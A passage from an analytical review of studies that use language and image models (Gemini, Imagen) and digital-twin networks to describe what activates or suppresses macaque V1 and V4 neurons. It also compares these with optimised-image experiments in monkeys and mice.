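In V4, the correlation rises when Imagen turns the hypotheses into pictures. Lad and colleagues say that the pictures recover what the text had lost. But Imagen worked only from prompts written from the hypotheses, so any information the pictures contain about a particular neuron must already have been in its hypothesis. More likely, the text embeddings measured that information poorly. Two hypotheses might differ by a few words about curvature or gloss, which would barely change the paragraph's embedding but would change the picture a lot.

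The last row of the table also has an advantage because it compares neural responses with neural responses, while all the other rows compare them with embeddings from a different model. This may explain part of the increase from 0.43 to 0.49.

Generated pictures were predicted to drive 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile in both V1 and V4, but they preserved the similarities between neurons only half as well in V1. Based on the squared correlations, one set of similarities accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in the other in V4 and about 6 per cent in V1. Orientation probably explains much of this difference. Two V1 neurons that prefer edges at different angles may have almost the same hypothesis, and both can pass because the affine search can rotate a picture to suit either one.

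### What the held-out images protect

To guard against circularity, the researchers split each neuron's 15 top photographs into groups of seven and eight. They used the seven to place similar neurons next to each other and the eight to calculate all the correlations.

This makes the displays of the similarities more trustworthy, because any blocks of similar neurons visible in the data from the eight photographs were not produced by arranging the neurons to fit noise in the same data. It does not change the correlation between the two sets, because rearranging the neurons moves the same pairs in both.

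A more serious overlap is that Gemini wrote each hypothesis from the captions of all 15 photographs, including the eight used for evaluation. The generated pictures could therefore resemble those eight partly because the hypothesis included details specific to them. Writing the hypothesis from only the other seven photographs would remove this problem. The effect may be small, since Gemini was instructed to give features that the photographs share, but nobody has measured it.

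To check whether chance could produce correlations this large, Lad and colleagues shuffled the neurons' labels in one set of similarities 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. In 95 per cent of shuffles, the correlation stayed below about 0.02 in V4 and 0.03 in V1, so even 0.25 is far higher than chance would likely produce.

The shuffles do not show how high the correlation could have gone, and the paper does not report a ceiling. A rough one would be the correlation between similarities calculated from seven photographs and those calculated from the other eight, since even these would not match perfectly. If the ceiling were 0.6, the V4 result of 0.49 would be excellent, but if it were 0.95, about half of the possible agreement would be missing.

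The correlations for captions and hypotheses can be explained without assuming that the visual cortex organises the world somewhat as language does. A detailed caption records what is in a picture, and visual neurons respond to what is in a picture, so the two will be correlated in any animal that sees. Lad and colleagues lean towards a less simple explanation, suggesting that language and higher visual areas share some constraints. Macaques have no language, so language cannot have shaped their neurons' responses. Conwell (2025) bases a test called the "monkey razor" on this, comparing four humans and six macaques who saw the same 1,000 images. If language models predict human brain activity because language has reshaped human vision, they should not predict activity in monkeys similarly well.

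### Biases that the models may share

Nearly every stage of the procedure is connected to ImageNet. The screening photographs come from it, the V4 twin uses a network trained to classify its images, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen probably overlap with it heavily. Lad and colleagues raise the concern that features common in ImageNet may be the ones that Gemini describes well, Imagen draws well and the twin responds to reliably. Readers could then mistake agreement among the models for a property of the monkey's neuron.

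Suppose, for example, that a V4 neuron responds to curved edges, but the twin's readout relies on a network feature that also responds to fur. The twin would rank photographs of furry animals among its top 15. Gemini would include fur in its captions and then in the hypothesis, and Imagen would generate new images of furry things. The twin would respond strongly to these images, so the hypothesis would pass even though the real neuron does not respond to fur.

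In reply, Lad and colleagues point to the random photographs, which pass through the same twin and so are subject to the same biases, but drive far fewer neurons into the top of the range. Shared bias alone therefore cannot explain the success of the generated pictures, and the hypotheses must contain information specific to each neuron.

The reply counters the idea that the twins respond strongly to anything resembling ImageNet, but it does not address the furry animals. Random photographs would rarely contain enough fur to excite the mistaken twin, so the gap between generated and random images would be just as wide as for a correct description. The gap shows that a hypothesis is at least partly true of the twin, but a systematic error in the twin would affect both columns. The random photographs also did not involve Gemini or Imagen, so they do not control for biases in those two models.

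A check by Karantzas and colleagues gives some protection against such errors. They found that separately trained models, including ones with a different architecture for V4, also gave high rankings to the photographs that the twins predicted would drive the neurons most strongly. The check would probably catch an error peculiar to one network, but it might miss one arising from the recordings. It used only photographs, so it does not show that the models would also agree about Imagen's pictures.

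Lad and colleagues concede that the random photographs can't show whether the results extend beyond ImageNet-like images. They suggest repeating the test with scientific images, artworks or synthetic patterns, ideally with twins whose networks were trained on unrelated image collections. Until then, they say, readers should treat the pass rates as conditional on an "ImageNet-centric ecosystem".

### How far the twins can stray from their training images

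Several studies suggest that this condition matters. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded responses to 8,233 natural images from seven macaques, mostly in areas beyond V4. Like the V4 twin, their models combined features from a fixed network with a linear readout for each neuron. In one set of tests, they held back the quarter of the images with the highest contrast, saturation or some other simple property, and trained the models on the rest. On the held-back images, the models explained only 20 to 66 per cent as much of the variation in responses as they did when the held-back images were chosen at random.

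These were all ordinary pictures, and the training and test images differed only in properties such as colour or brightness. Pictures from Imagen could easily differ from photographs in the same ways, for example by being more saturated. Equalising the contrast would remove one such difference. Lad and colleagues say they did this for the screening photographs but do not say whether they did it for the generated pictures.

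For V4, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) compared two more distant kinds of image. Models were trained on responses to rendered objects placed on natural backgrounds, then tested on similar images and on abstract patterns produced by an optimisation procedure. For a model built on ResNet50, correlations between predicted and actual responses were above 0.6 at 85 per cent of recording sites when the images were similar to the training set. On the abstract patterns, only 38 per cent of sites had correlations above 0.6, and 40 per cent fell below 0.4, the level below which Lad and colleagues would have discarded a neuron.

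Their study also found that models built on adversarially trained networks often generalised substantially better, and the V4 twin uses such a network. The advantage did not grow steadily with the degree of robustness, so it is not guaranteed for any particular network. Imagen's pictures are also much closer to photographs than the abstract patterns were, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller.

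Distance from the training images does seem to matter in this way. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) trained models on brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. They tested the models on 284 synthetic images, including noise, spiral gratings and single words, and found that the models failed more badly the further an image was from the training set. Human brain scans pool the activity of very many neurons, so these results can't give an error rate for single macaque neurons.

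Madan and colleagues found a similar relation using a measure that would be easy to apply to Imagen's pictures. They used a network's features to measure the distance from each test image to the most similar training image, then averaged these distances over the test set. Predictions tended to be worse when the average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across their many tests. Nobody has published such distances for the pictures made from the V1 and V4 hypotheses. If most of those pictures were at least as close to the training photographs as the twins' test photographs were, the predicted responses would be about as reliable as the test scores suggest.

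The predicted responses may still be too high, because the affine search keeps whichever copy has the highest predicted response, which favours copies whose response the twin overestimates. The random photographs go through the same selection, so the comparison between the columns may be fair even if the individual predictions are too high. Lad and colleagues base their confidence partly on an earlier animal study, *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, which found that images optimised on comparable twins drove V4 neurons more strongly than matched natural images did. They consider showing their own generated images to monkeys an essential next step.

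## Images meant to suppress a neuron

If some images make a neuron fire less than it does at rest, a description of what activates it covers only part of its behaviour. Lad and colleagues therefore had Gemini write a second hypothesis, about the features that lower the response, for 166 of their V4 neurons and 343 of their V1 neurons. The images generated from these hypotheses did about as well as the activating ones in V4 but failed for more than 40% of the neurons in V1, and nobody has established why.

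### Low responses and suppression

If a neuron fires 20 spikes per second while the monkey looks at a blank grey screen, an image that brings the rate down to 5 has suppressed it. A second neuron might be silent in front of the grey screen, fire strongly at curved edges and stay silent for everything else. Its firing rate cannot fall below zero, so most images give it its lowest possible response without suppressing it, simply because they lack curved edges. Its 15 least activating photographs could be an almost arbitrary draw from hundreds of thousands, and we would learn nothing about the neuron from a description of what they share.

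Suppression is also hard to measure when the baseline is low. A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second produces about 60 spikes over 30 windows of 100 milliseconds. If an image halves that count to 30, the drop is easy to detect, because chance variation is only about eight spikes if the spikes occur independently. At one spike per second, the expected count is three, and the neuron would fire no spikes about 5 per cent of the time even if the image had no effect.

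A response percentile alone does not distinguish the two cases, because every neuron has a bottom one per cent of responses. The researcher also has to know the neuron's baseline.

### Selecting neurons by skewness

Karantzas and colleagues recorded from two monkeys for each area. They measured each neuron's baseline in the 300 milliseconds before the first image of each trial, while the monkey looked at a grey screen. Neurons with high baselines tended to have less skewed responses to natural images, spread above and below the baseline.

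The researchers used skewness to decide which neurons to examine for suppression. Skewness is the average, over all images, of

((r − μ) ÷ σ)³

where r is the response to an image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the responses. Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a few very strong responses make the result large and positive. They chose a cut-off of 2, below which neurons count as non-sparse, because they treat the exponential distribution as the signature of an efficient sparse code. They say that this is a convenience, since skewness varies continuously across neurons.

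The skewness cut-off is a rough substitute for measuring baseline firing. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve centred on its firing threshold, the neuron is silent for half of all images and fires in proportion to the input for the rest. Its responses have a skewness of about 1.6, so it counts as non-sparse even though it has no baseline firing to suppress. Karantzas and colleagues also found that neurons with low baselines vary widely in skewness, probably because a neuron that prefers a common feature responds to many images. Skewness calculated from the twins' predictions agreed only moderately with skewness calculated from recorded responses, with correlations of 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so some neurons near the cut-off are probably misclassified.

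### Preferred and non-preferred features

To find the features that most excite or suppress a neuron, Karantzas and colleagues screened photographs with the digital twins. They also optimised images from noise to make the predicted response as high or as low as possible.

In V1, the least activating images had structure, like the most activating ones. Some showed stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, which have long been known to suppress V1 neurons, but others differed in stripe width, stripe position or texture. In V4, one arrangement of contours or colours might suppress a neuron that preferred another.

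Karantzas and colleagues compared these results with two textbook models of V1 neurons. A simple cell responds to an edge at an exact position, with the bright half on a particular side. The simulated simple cell responded least to the same pattern shifted so that light and dark changed places. A complex cell responds to an edge of its preferred orientation anywhere in its receptive field. The simulated complex cell had no consistent least activating pattern, because many unrelated images produced equally weak responses. The researchers argue that neither model accounts for the variety they found in real V1 neurons.

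They also tested whether the least activating images resemble one another, using the same rendered scenes and similarity model, DreamSim, as for the most activating ones. The ten least activating scenes were significantly alike for all 168 V4 neurons tested and for 281 of 315 V1 neurons, compared with 293 V1 neurons for the most activating scenes. This is good evidence that the low end of the ranking is usually not arbitrary.

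### Between the two extremes

The researchers next tested whether responses change gradually between the two kinds of feature. For each V4 neuron, they scored 200,000 rendered scenes on their similarity to the most activating images and on their similarity to the least activating images. They then fitted a linear model to predict the twin's response from the two scores.

On average, the two scores accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse neurons. These figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent when random images replaced both sets of reference images. Replacing only the least activating images made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed them for sparse ones, as one would expect if particular features suppress only the non-sparse neurons.

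The abstract describes the responses as varying "approximately linearly" between the two extremes. That seems to overstate a fit that leaves 77 per cent of the variation unexplained, although DreamSim's measure of similarity surely misses some of what matters to a V4 neuron. The fit was worse in V1, which the researchers attribute to how poorly DreamSim captures simple features such as stripe width.

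They also found that neurons in the same area share features. An image that strongly activates one neuron is unusually likely to produce either a very strong or a very weak response in others, including neurons in the other monkey, whereas random photographs produce responses spread evenly over the percentiles. A picture with any feature that affects V4 neurons may therefore push many of them towards either extreme, which is another reason to prefer pictures generated from other neurons' hypotheses as a control.

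### What the recordings confirm

The evidence for suppression in monkeys in this study comes from photographs the animals had already seen. Karantzas and colleagues repeated their check on the held-out test images, this time using the image with the lowest predicted response. Non-sparse neurons generally responded to this image below the baseline. In sparse neurons, the recorded responses to these images were spread almost evenly over the whole ranking, so the twin's predictions did not help identify which images would produce the weakest response.

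This supports excluding sparse neurons, but it is a weak test of the twins because the least activating of 75 test images is an ordinary unfavourable photograph, whereas the 15 least activating photographs are the lowest 15 of 1.2 million. The separately trained models also ranked those 15 at the bottom, but the monkeys never saw them or the optimised images in a follow-up session.

### The reviewers' objections

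In the reviews that *eLife* published alongside the paper, the editors called the evidence "compelling", and the second reviewer was enthusiastic. The first reviewer raised several objections besides the loss of half the V4 neurons. Karantzas and colleagues answered these by revising the text, without new analyses.

One objection was that scaling all images to the same norm removes the effect of contrast only if neurons respond linearly, and many don't. The researchers withdrew their claim that the scaling ensured that differences in response reflected features, and now say that contrast may still have an effect, particularly among the least activating images. A photograph could therefore rank among them partly because its contrast is spread thinly over the receptive field, whatever it depicts.

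The reviewer also doubted how new the finding was. Earlier studies had reported suppression by particular natural images and complex objects, and the reviewer was not sure that the term "dual feature selectivity" was a major advance. The researchers added citations and argued that their contribution is the more general claim that the preferred and non-preferred features of neurons in an area come from a common set. The shared responses across neurons and monkeys give this some support, though the researchers have not identified the set.

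A third objection was that the main result should be visible in the thousands of recorded responses, without a twin whose predictions for most of the 1.2 million photographs nobody can check. The researchers replied that twins make other things possible, such as screening far more images than a monkey could view. This is true but does not answer the objection, because they could also have looked for suppression in the recordings. Another laboratory has done much of this.

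### Suppressive photographs shown to a monkey

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) began with recorded responses to natural images. Each image followed a blank grey screen, so the previous image was less likely to affect the response. For 219 V4 neurons, the median skewness was 0.87, far below 2. Published recordings gave medians of 0.41 for another set of V4 neurons, 1.17 for V1 and 0.69 for inferotemporal cortex, a later area involved in object recognition.

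In the image classifier ResNet50, by contrast, the median skewness of the artificial units rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one. These units convert a negative weighted sum to zero, so their output cannot fall below zero and has no baseline above it. An image can make the weighted sum very negative without changing the output, so a test of suppression would have to use the sum itself.

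The skewness figures for V4 may be somewhat low. Karantzas and colleagues describe the electrode arrays in this study as multi-unit, meaning that one channel can pick up several neurons. If a channel adds up n independent neurons with the same response distribution, the skewness falls by a factor of √n, so four neurons with a skewness of 2 would look like one with a skewness of 1. But pooling cannot create suppression, because if no neuron on the channel drops below its baseline, their sum can't either.

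The experiment with the monkey is therefore more informative than the skewness. Gondur and colleagues trained models on V4 responses from several sessions and used the models to screen 500,000 natural images. For each neuron, they kept the ten images with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest. In a later session, they showed the monkey these images along with hundreds of random ones.

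The typical neuron's median response to its ten predicted preferred images ranked at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to the random images. For the "anti-preferred" images, those predicted to give the weakest responses, the typical rank was the 5.5th percentile. In a time course from one neuron, firing dropped below baseline while an anti-preferred image was on the screen. Across neurons, responses to the anti-preferred images were significantly weaker than responses to the blank screen that came straight afterwards. A neuron might rebound briefly when a suppressive image disappears, which would exaggerate this difference, so the blank screen before the image would be a better baseline. Even so, these results are the best evidence that a model can pick out photographs that suppress real V4 neurons.

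The models predicted that the anti-preferred images would produce responses in the lowest 0.002 per cent, but the responses of the monkey's neurons were typically at the 5.5th percentile. Some of the gap comes from noise in the recordings, which widens the spread of responses to the random images, and some probably comes from errors in the models. If a model predicts a response below the 1st percentile for another image, the animal's actual response may therefore be much less extreme.

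Gondur and colleagues found that a neuron's preferred feature gives little information about its anti-preferred one, so a researcher has to derive the suppressive hypothesis separately instead of inverting the activating one. Models trained on responses to both preferred and anti-preferred images predicted responses to other images better than models trained on preferred images alone. People who had to infer a V4 neuron's tuning from example images also relied on the anti-preferred ones, but they did not when inferring the tuning of units in an artificial network.

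### Hypotheses about suppression

For each neuron below the skewness cut-off, Lad and colleagues repeated the activation procedure using the 15 least activating photographs, with 15 prompts for each suppressive hypothesis. This time, the affine search kept the copy of each generated picture or random photograph with the lowest predicted response.

| Area | Response percentile | Neurons passing with generated images | Neurons passing with random photographs |
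|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | below 10th | 99.4% (165) | 45.2% (75) |
| V4 | below 5th | 97.6% (162) | 13.3% (22) |
| V4 | below 1st | 78.9% (131) | 0.0% (0) |
| V1 | below 10th | 59.5% (204) | 43.8% |
| V1 | below 5th | 56.6% (194) | 23.5% |
| V1 | below 1st | 47.8% (164) | 4.0% |

The V4 result is a strong finding about the twins. The generated pictures beat the random photographs by 84 percentage points at the 5th percentile and 79 at the 1st. It does not quite show suppression, because the paper does not report how many of the predicted responses were below the neuron's baseline. Most of them probably were, because the responses of non-sparse neurons tend to fall on both sides of the baseline.

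### Two groups of V1 neurons

Of the 204 V1 neurons that pass below the 10th percentile, 164 (80 per cent) also pass below the stricter 1st percentile. The proportion in V4 is 79 per cent. So where the V1 pictures work at all, they work about as well as those for V4. The difference between the areas comes from 139 V1 neurons that fail even at the 10th percentile, compared with one in V4.

Few of the V1 failures were near misses. Of the 35 V4 neurons that failed at the 1st percentile, 34 passed at the 10th. Of the 179 V1 neurons that failed at the 1st percentile, only 40 (22 per cent) passed at the 10th. With random photographs, the equivalent figure for V1 is about 41 per cent.

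Oddly, random photographs do better here than pictures designed to suppress the neuron. The designed pictures may contain something that keeps these neurons active, such as a clear edge. Or the hypotheses may have worked for most of the neurons that random photographs easily suppress, which would leave the difficult neurons among the failures. Results for individual neurons would settle this, but the paper gives only totals.

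The V1 figures are easier to explain if each neuron's score comes from its median picture rather than its best one. Fifteen unaltered random photographs would include at least one from the lowest tenth for 79 per cent of neurons, more than the 59.5 per cent in the table. Scores based on the best picture could also produce the lower figure if the 15 pictures from one poor hypothesis were so alike that they all failed together.

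### Testing the proposed explanations

Lad and colleagues say they can only speculate about the shortfall. They suggest that there may be many ways to suppress a V1 neuron, that words may be too coarse to describe its features, and that image models may render those features imprecisely.

There are probably many ways to suppress a V1 neuron. After the affine search, random photographs drove the responses of 23.5 per cent of V1 neurons below the 5th percentile but only 8.1 per cent above the 95th, so low responses seem easier to reach by accident. By itself, this should make it easier for a hypothesis to pass, because it would need to describe only one of those ways.

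The existence of several ways to suppress a neuron is a problem only if the 15 photographs mix them. Suppose five show fine diagonal stripes, five show coarse texture and five show an edge with its bright and dark sides the wrong way round. A single description of all 15 might be "textured surfaces with some linear structure", and images generated from it might not suppress the neuron at all. The similarity results are some evidence against such mixing, since the least activating scenes were significantly alike in 89 per cent of the V1 neurons tested. But ten images can be more alike than random ones and still fall into two or three groups, and DreamSim is poor at measuring the features that matter in V1.

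The activating hypotheses for V1 weaken the argument about coarse words, because they use the same vocabulary and their images passed at the 95th percentile for 96.1 per cent of neurons. Errors in orientation can hardly be responsible, because the search tries every angle. For a neuron resembling a simple cell, the search can even turn the preferred pattern into the least preferred one, since rotating a centred edge by 180 degrees swaps its light and dark sides.

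Stripe width, or spatial frequency, is a better candidate because the search can barely change the scale, but that limit applied to the activating pictures too. Lad and colleagues point out that an imprecise picture could still fall within the broad range of suppressive images while missing the narrower range of activating ones. By that reasoning, suppression should be easier than activation in V1, but the results show the reverse. The same objection applies to imprecise rendering. Stripe width and imprecise rendering could both still contribute if suppression in some V1 neurons depends on finer detail than activation does, but without an assumption like this, neither explains the asymmetry.

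Some of the 343 neurons may also have little baseline firing to suppress, a possibility Lad and colleagues do not list. The skewness cut-off lets such neurons in, and V1 neurons that prefer common edges are likely examples. The twin would rank their weakest responses by tiny differences, so a picture could leave a neuron nearly silent and still miss the lowest tenth. This would fit the sharp division between neurons that pass easily and neurons that fail completely. The similarity results again suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, because only 34 of the 315 V1 neurons lacked a significant resemblance among their least activating scenes, far fewer than the number that failed.

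### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could use the twins to distinguish most of these explanations without another recording. The first step is to sort the 343 neurons by the baselines that Karantzas and colleagues have already recorded. If the failures are mostly among neurons with very low baselines, those neurons probably showed little suppression to describe.

For the remaining failures, the researchers could skip the hypothesis and have Imagen regenerate each least activating photograph from its own caption, as they did to check the captions. This time they would measure the twin's response after the same affine search. If the regenerated pictures suppress the neuron, the captions and the rendering are good enough, and the failures come from merging 15 captions into one paragraph. Grouping the photographs by appearance and writing a hypothesis for each group should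 then raise the pass rate.

If the regenerated pictures do not suppress the neuron, the problem is either the caption or Imagen's rendering of it. A drawing program could help show which, because it can produce stripes and edges of an exact width, angle and position. The researchers would first copy the main pattern of a suppressive photograph exactly and confirm that the copy suppresses the twin. They would then draw many versions that fit the caption equally well, randomly choosing whatever details it leaves open. For example, if the caption says "fine stripes" and only some of the widths that fit those words suppress the neuron, the caption is too imprecise. If nearly all the versions suppress the neuron but Imagen's pictures do not, the problem is the rendering. Running the same steps on neurons that passed would show how much suppression is normally lost at each stage.

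## Optimised images tested on living neurons

Lad and colleagues did not show their generated pictures to a monkey. Other groups have run that test with optimised images, which are made without a description in words. These images usually made the neurons respond more strongly than well-chosen photographs did, though less reliably than the models predicted.

### Evolving pictures from live firing

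In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) optimised images without needing a model of the neuron. They used an image generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. It had learned what natural images look like from more than a million ImageNet photographs. Because changing the code changes the picture, they could measure the neuron's firing in response to each picture and search for codes that made it fire more.

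Each experiment began with 40 codes for grey textures. The monkey saw the picture generated from each code for 100 milliseconds. The researchers counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the background rate. They kept the ten codes that produced the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering codes from the previous round, favouring those that had produced more firing. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

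They ran 46 of these experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Responses to the evolved pictures changed significantly in 45 of them, with an average increase of between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. During the same sessions, the monkeys saw reference images, such as faces, body parts and places. The strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural image in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21.

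These responses were all measured, so a model's errors could not have inflated them, but noise could. A long experiment produces several thousand evolved pictures, and the strongest of that many noisy responses is partly due to luck. A retest of one neuron gives some reassurance. Two days after evolving pictures for the neuron, the researchers showed the monkey the best picture from each round again, along with 2,550 natural images, and averaged the neuron's responses over 10 to 12 presentations of each. Pictures from late rounds still produced stronger responses than pictures from early ones.

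Some evolved pictures resembled animals or people the monkeys knew. At one site, photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown produced slightly stronger responses than the evolved pictures, which looked a little like that person. "A person in a mask" might describe what that site responds to. But other evolved pictures fit no obvious category, and it is hard to see what prompt would produce a picture that excites those neurons as strongly.

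### Optimising pictures through a model

Searching with live firing uses up recording time, and every score is noisy. With a model of the neuron, a computer can do the searching between recordings. The usual method is gradient ascent. It works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the predicted response, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the predicted response

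Willeke and colleagues used this method for neurons in macaque V4 in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. They started from random noise and repeated the step 1,000 times. After each step, they blurred the image slightly to prevent pixel-level artefacts from building up, and kept its overall contrast below a fixed limit.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) also used a model of V4 to optimise images, with two goals (MIT News, *Putting vision models to the test*). They first showed the same images to monkeys and to an artificial network trained to recognise objects, then matched each recorded V4 site to the network, working with five to 40 sites at a time. A site is the activity that one electrode picks up, which may come from several neurons.

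One goal, called stretching, was to make a chosen site as active as possible. On average, the sites were about 40 per cent more active for the synthesised images than for natural images like those used to train the model.

The other goal was to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. This is harder, because nearby sites often respond to similar features. A common way to turn such a goal into a single number is the softmax:

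score = exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ)]

Here r₁ is the target's predicted response, and the other terms are the responses of its neighbours. If the target's response is 3 and two neighbours are at 0, the score is 0.91. If the target stays at 3 but the neighbours rise to 2, the score falls to 0.58. Optimising this score favours images that activate the target more than its neighbours. For most of the sites tested, the researchers could raise the target's activity with little increase in the others.

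Lad and colleagues' pass-or-fail test did not include this second goal, since a picture only had to drive its own neuron to pass.

### Recording, modelling and returning to the same neuron

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) named the full cycle an "inception loop" in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,000 natural images while imaging the activity of more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex. The imaging measures a fluorescent signal that follows a neuron's spiking, so the responses are in arbitrary units instead of spike counts. Overnight, they trained a network on the recordings and synthesised an optimised image for each of 150 neurons. On the following days, they used a three-dimensional scan of the tissue to find the same neurons again, and showed the mouse the new images.

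Willeke and colleagues had to complete the cycle in a single day because they inserted a thin probe into V4 afresh for each session and could not record the same neurons again later. After a monkey had viewed thousands of photographs, they kept the probe in place while they trained the models. They then chose the six neurons that the models predicted best and showed the monkey the optimised images for those neurons. They used spike shapes and responses to repeated photographs to help check that they were still recording the same neurons.

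### Optimised images against the best natural ones

Both groups compared the optimised images with natural images likely to excite the neurons strongly, whereas Lad and colleagues used randomly chosen photographs for comparison. Walker and colleagues used their model to search 5,000 new photographs for the patch predicted to excite each neuron most. They cut each patch to the size and position of the neuron's optimised image and gave it the same contrast.

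The optimised image produced a stronger measured response than the natural patch in 114 of 150 neurons. This difference was statistically significant in 52 neurons, while the natural patch produced a significantly stronger response in 11. If the two images had been equally effective for every neuron, chance would have produced about four significant results in each direction, so a few neurons probably did respond more strongly to the natural patch.

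The model predicted that the optimised image would have a large advantage. On average, only about two of the 5,000 patches were predicted to evoke more than three quarters of the response to the optimised image. In the animal, however, the optimised image evoked a weaker response than the patches in 36 neurons, roughly one in four. Noise in the recordings will explain some of these cases, but the advantage was clearly less reliable than predicted.

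The optimised images did better against Gabor functions, the fading patches of stripes used in the textbook account of V1. The researchers also searched for the Gabor function that most excited each model neuron. The optimised image drove a stronger response than this Gabor function in 131 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 93, and a significantly weaker one in only two. Many of the optimised images had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, so the description "responds to an oriented edge" leaves out something that affects the neuron's response, at least in mouse V1.

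In macaque V4, Willeke and colleagues chose seven controls for each neuron from crops of 5,000 photographs. They tested 55 neurons in one monkey, and the optimised images produced higher responses on average. They compared averages across neurons, but the share of neurons that responded more to the optimised image can be roughly estimated from the strength of their statistical result. If the differences between the paired responses follow a bell curve, that share was about four in five. This is close to the rate in mice, although the comparison was probably with each neuron's average response to its seven controls, which is easier to exceed than its response to the best control.

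Each neuron was also shown the images optimised for other neurons in the same session. It responded most strongly to its own optimised image, then to its own natural controls, and less to the images optimised for other neurons. So the optimised images were not simply bold patterns that excite V4 neurons in general. The images generated from text have not yet been tested this way.

The mouse results also suggest how far an image that passes at the 99th response percentile can fall short of the strongest response. In the model of Walker and colleagues, an average of 1.6 per cent of the natural patches produced more than half of the response to the optimised image. An image that just reaches the 99th percentile would therefore produce a little more than half of the largest response found with the model. Macaque neurons may well differ, especially the many V4 neurons with graded responses.

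### Different images that drive the same neuron

A single optimised image shows little about what can change without reducing the response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesised 20 images for each neuron. They made the images as different from one another as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping each predicted response at or above 85 per cent of the response to the neuron's best image.

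Many of the resulting sets had a structure that the researchers had not expected from textbook V1 neurons. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any piece of a particular texture. The researchers suggest that such neurons may help detect object boundaries, where a fine texture meets a coarser one.

When the researchers showed the images to mice, the average measured response across 500 neurons was 75 per cent of the response to the single best image, ten percentage points below the predicted minimum. In a smaller experiment with 149 neurons and more repeats of each image, the figure was 74 per cent. The researchers call this close to the prediction, which seems fair. But the percentages are relative to the measured response to the best image, so an error that inflated the predictions for all the images equally would not show up in them.

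The experiment included controls to test whether the neurons tolerated certain changes to their best images only because the changes were small. For each neuron, one set of control images changed the best image by the same amount in pixels but in random directions, and another consisted of natural patches at the same distance from the best image. Both kinds produced much weaker responses, so the neurons tolerated some changes better than others of the same size.

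The invariances in a semantic hypothesis are also claims of this kind, but Lad and colleagues tested only changes that a hypothesis allowed. They did not make pictures with changes of similar size that violated it, such as a glossy cube in place of a glossy sphere. Without such pictures, a strong response to varied pictures cannot show which parts of the description the neuron depends on.

### Why measured responses fall short

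The models were less accurate for images unlike those they had learned from. MIT News reports that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's models were about 54 per cent accurate at predicting responses to the synthesised images, against nearly 90 per cent for natural images. The stretching experiment succeeded even though the model was often wrong about the images it had produced. For synthesis, the model must correctly predict which direction raises the response, but its prediction of the response's size can be quite wrong.

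Ren and Bashivan found a similar drop for V4 when they tested abstract synthetic patterns. To look for the cause, they reversed the procedure and fitted a model to responses to these patterns. It predicted responses to other synthetic patterns better than the original model had, but hardly worked at all for naturalistic images. The underlying network evidently had features that were useful for both kinds of image, but the weights learned from one kind did not carry over to the other. A fairly simple remedy for pictures made from text may be to include a few hundred of them in the recordings used to train the twin.

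Willeke and colleagues found no such drop. In their 55 neurons, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 for both ordinary photographs and the images in the retest. But the retest used one optimised image and seven natural crops for each of six neurons, so only six of the 48 images were synthetic. The models could have been considerably worse at predicting responses to those six without changing the correlation much.

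Even a model that is equally good at all kinds of image will overestimate the responses to the images it ranks highest, because some of them rank there through error. Suppose predicted and measured responses both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. An image predicted to be z standard deviations above the mean should then, on average, produce a measured response of only ρ × z standard deviations above it. In percentiles:

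| Predicted position among ImageNet photographs | Expected percentile if ρ = 0.4 | If ρ = 0.6 | If ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 74th | 84th | 91st |
| 99th percentile | 82nd | 92nd | 97th |
| 15th-ranked of 1.28 million | 95th | 99.4th | 99.96th |

The preferred photographs that Gondur and colleagues showed to a monkey give a rough check of the formula. Their predicted rank corresponds to a response more than four standard deviations above the mean, while their typical measured rank, the 98.5th percentile, corresponds to about 2.2 standard deviations. The measured response was therefore about half as far above the mean as predicted, which matches the formula for a correlation near 0.5.

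Lad and colleagues accepted twins with correlations as low as 0.4, though many of their twins must have higher correlations. With a correlation of 0.6, an image predicted to be at the 99th percentile has about a one in eight chance of actually reaching it. The share of V4 neurons that pass that threshold in a monkey might therefore be much smaller than the predicted 84.4 per cent.

This is probably too pessimistic. Many of the generated pictures will have had predicted responses well above the threshold, not exactly on it. Noise in the recordings lowers a twin's correlation without making the twin worse. The formula also treats the picture as a random draw from all images with that predicted response, but a correct description would be a separate reason to expect a strong response. The expected responses to random photographs would also shrink towards the middle, so the generated pictures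 should still produce stronger responses. However, the animal experiments give little support for treating predicted pass rates as forecasts of measured ones.

### Objections to relying on one network

Two reviewers of the V4 study by Willeke and colleagues raised objections that apply to any work with digital twins. *eLife* published the reviews with the unrevised paper and without replies.

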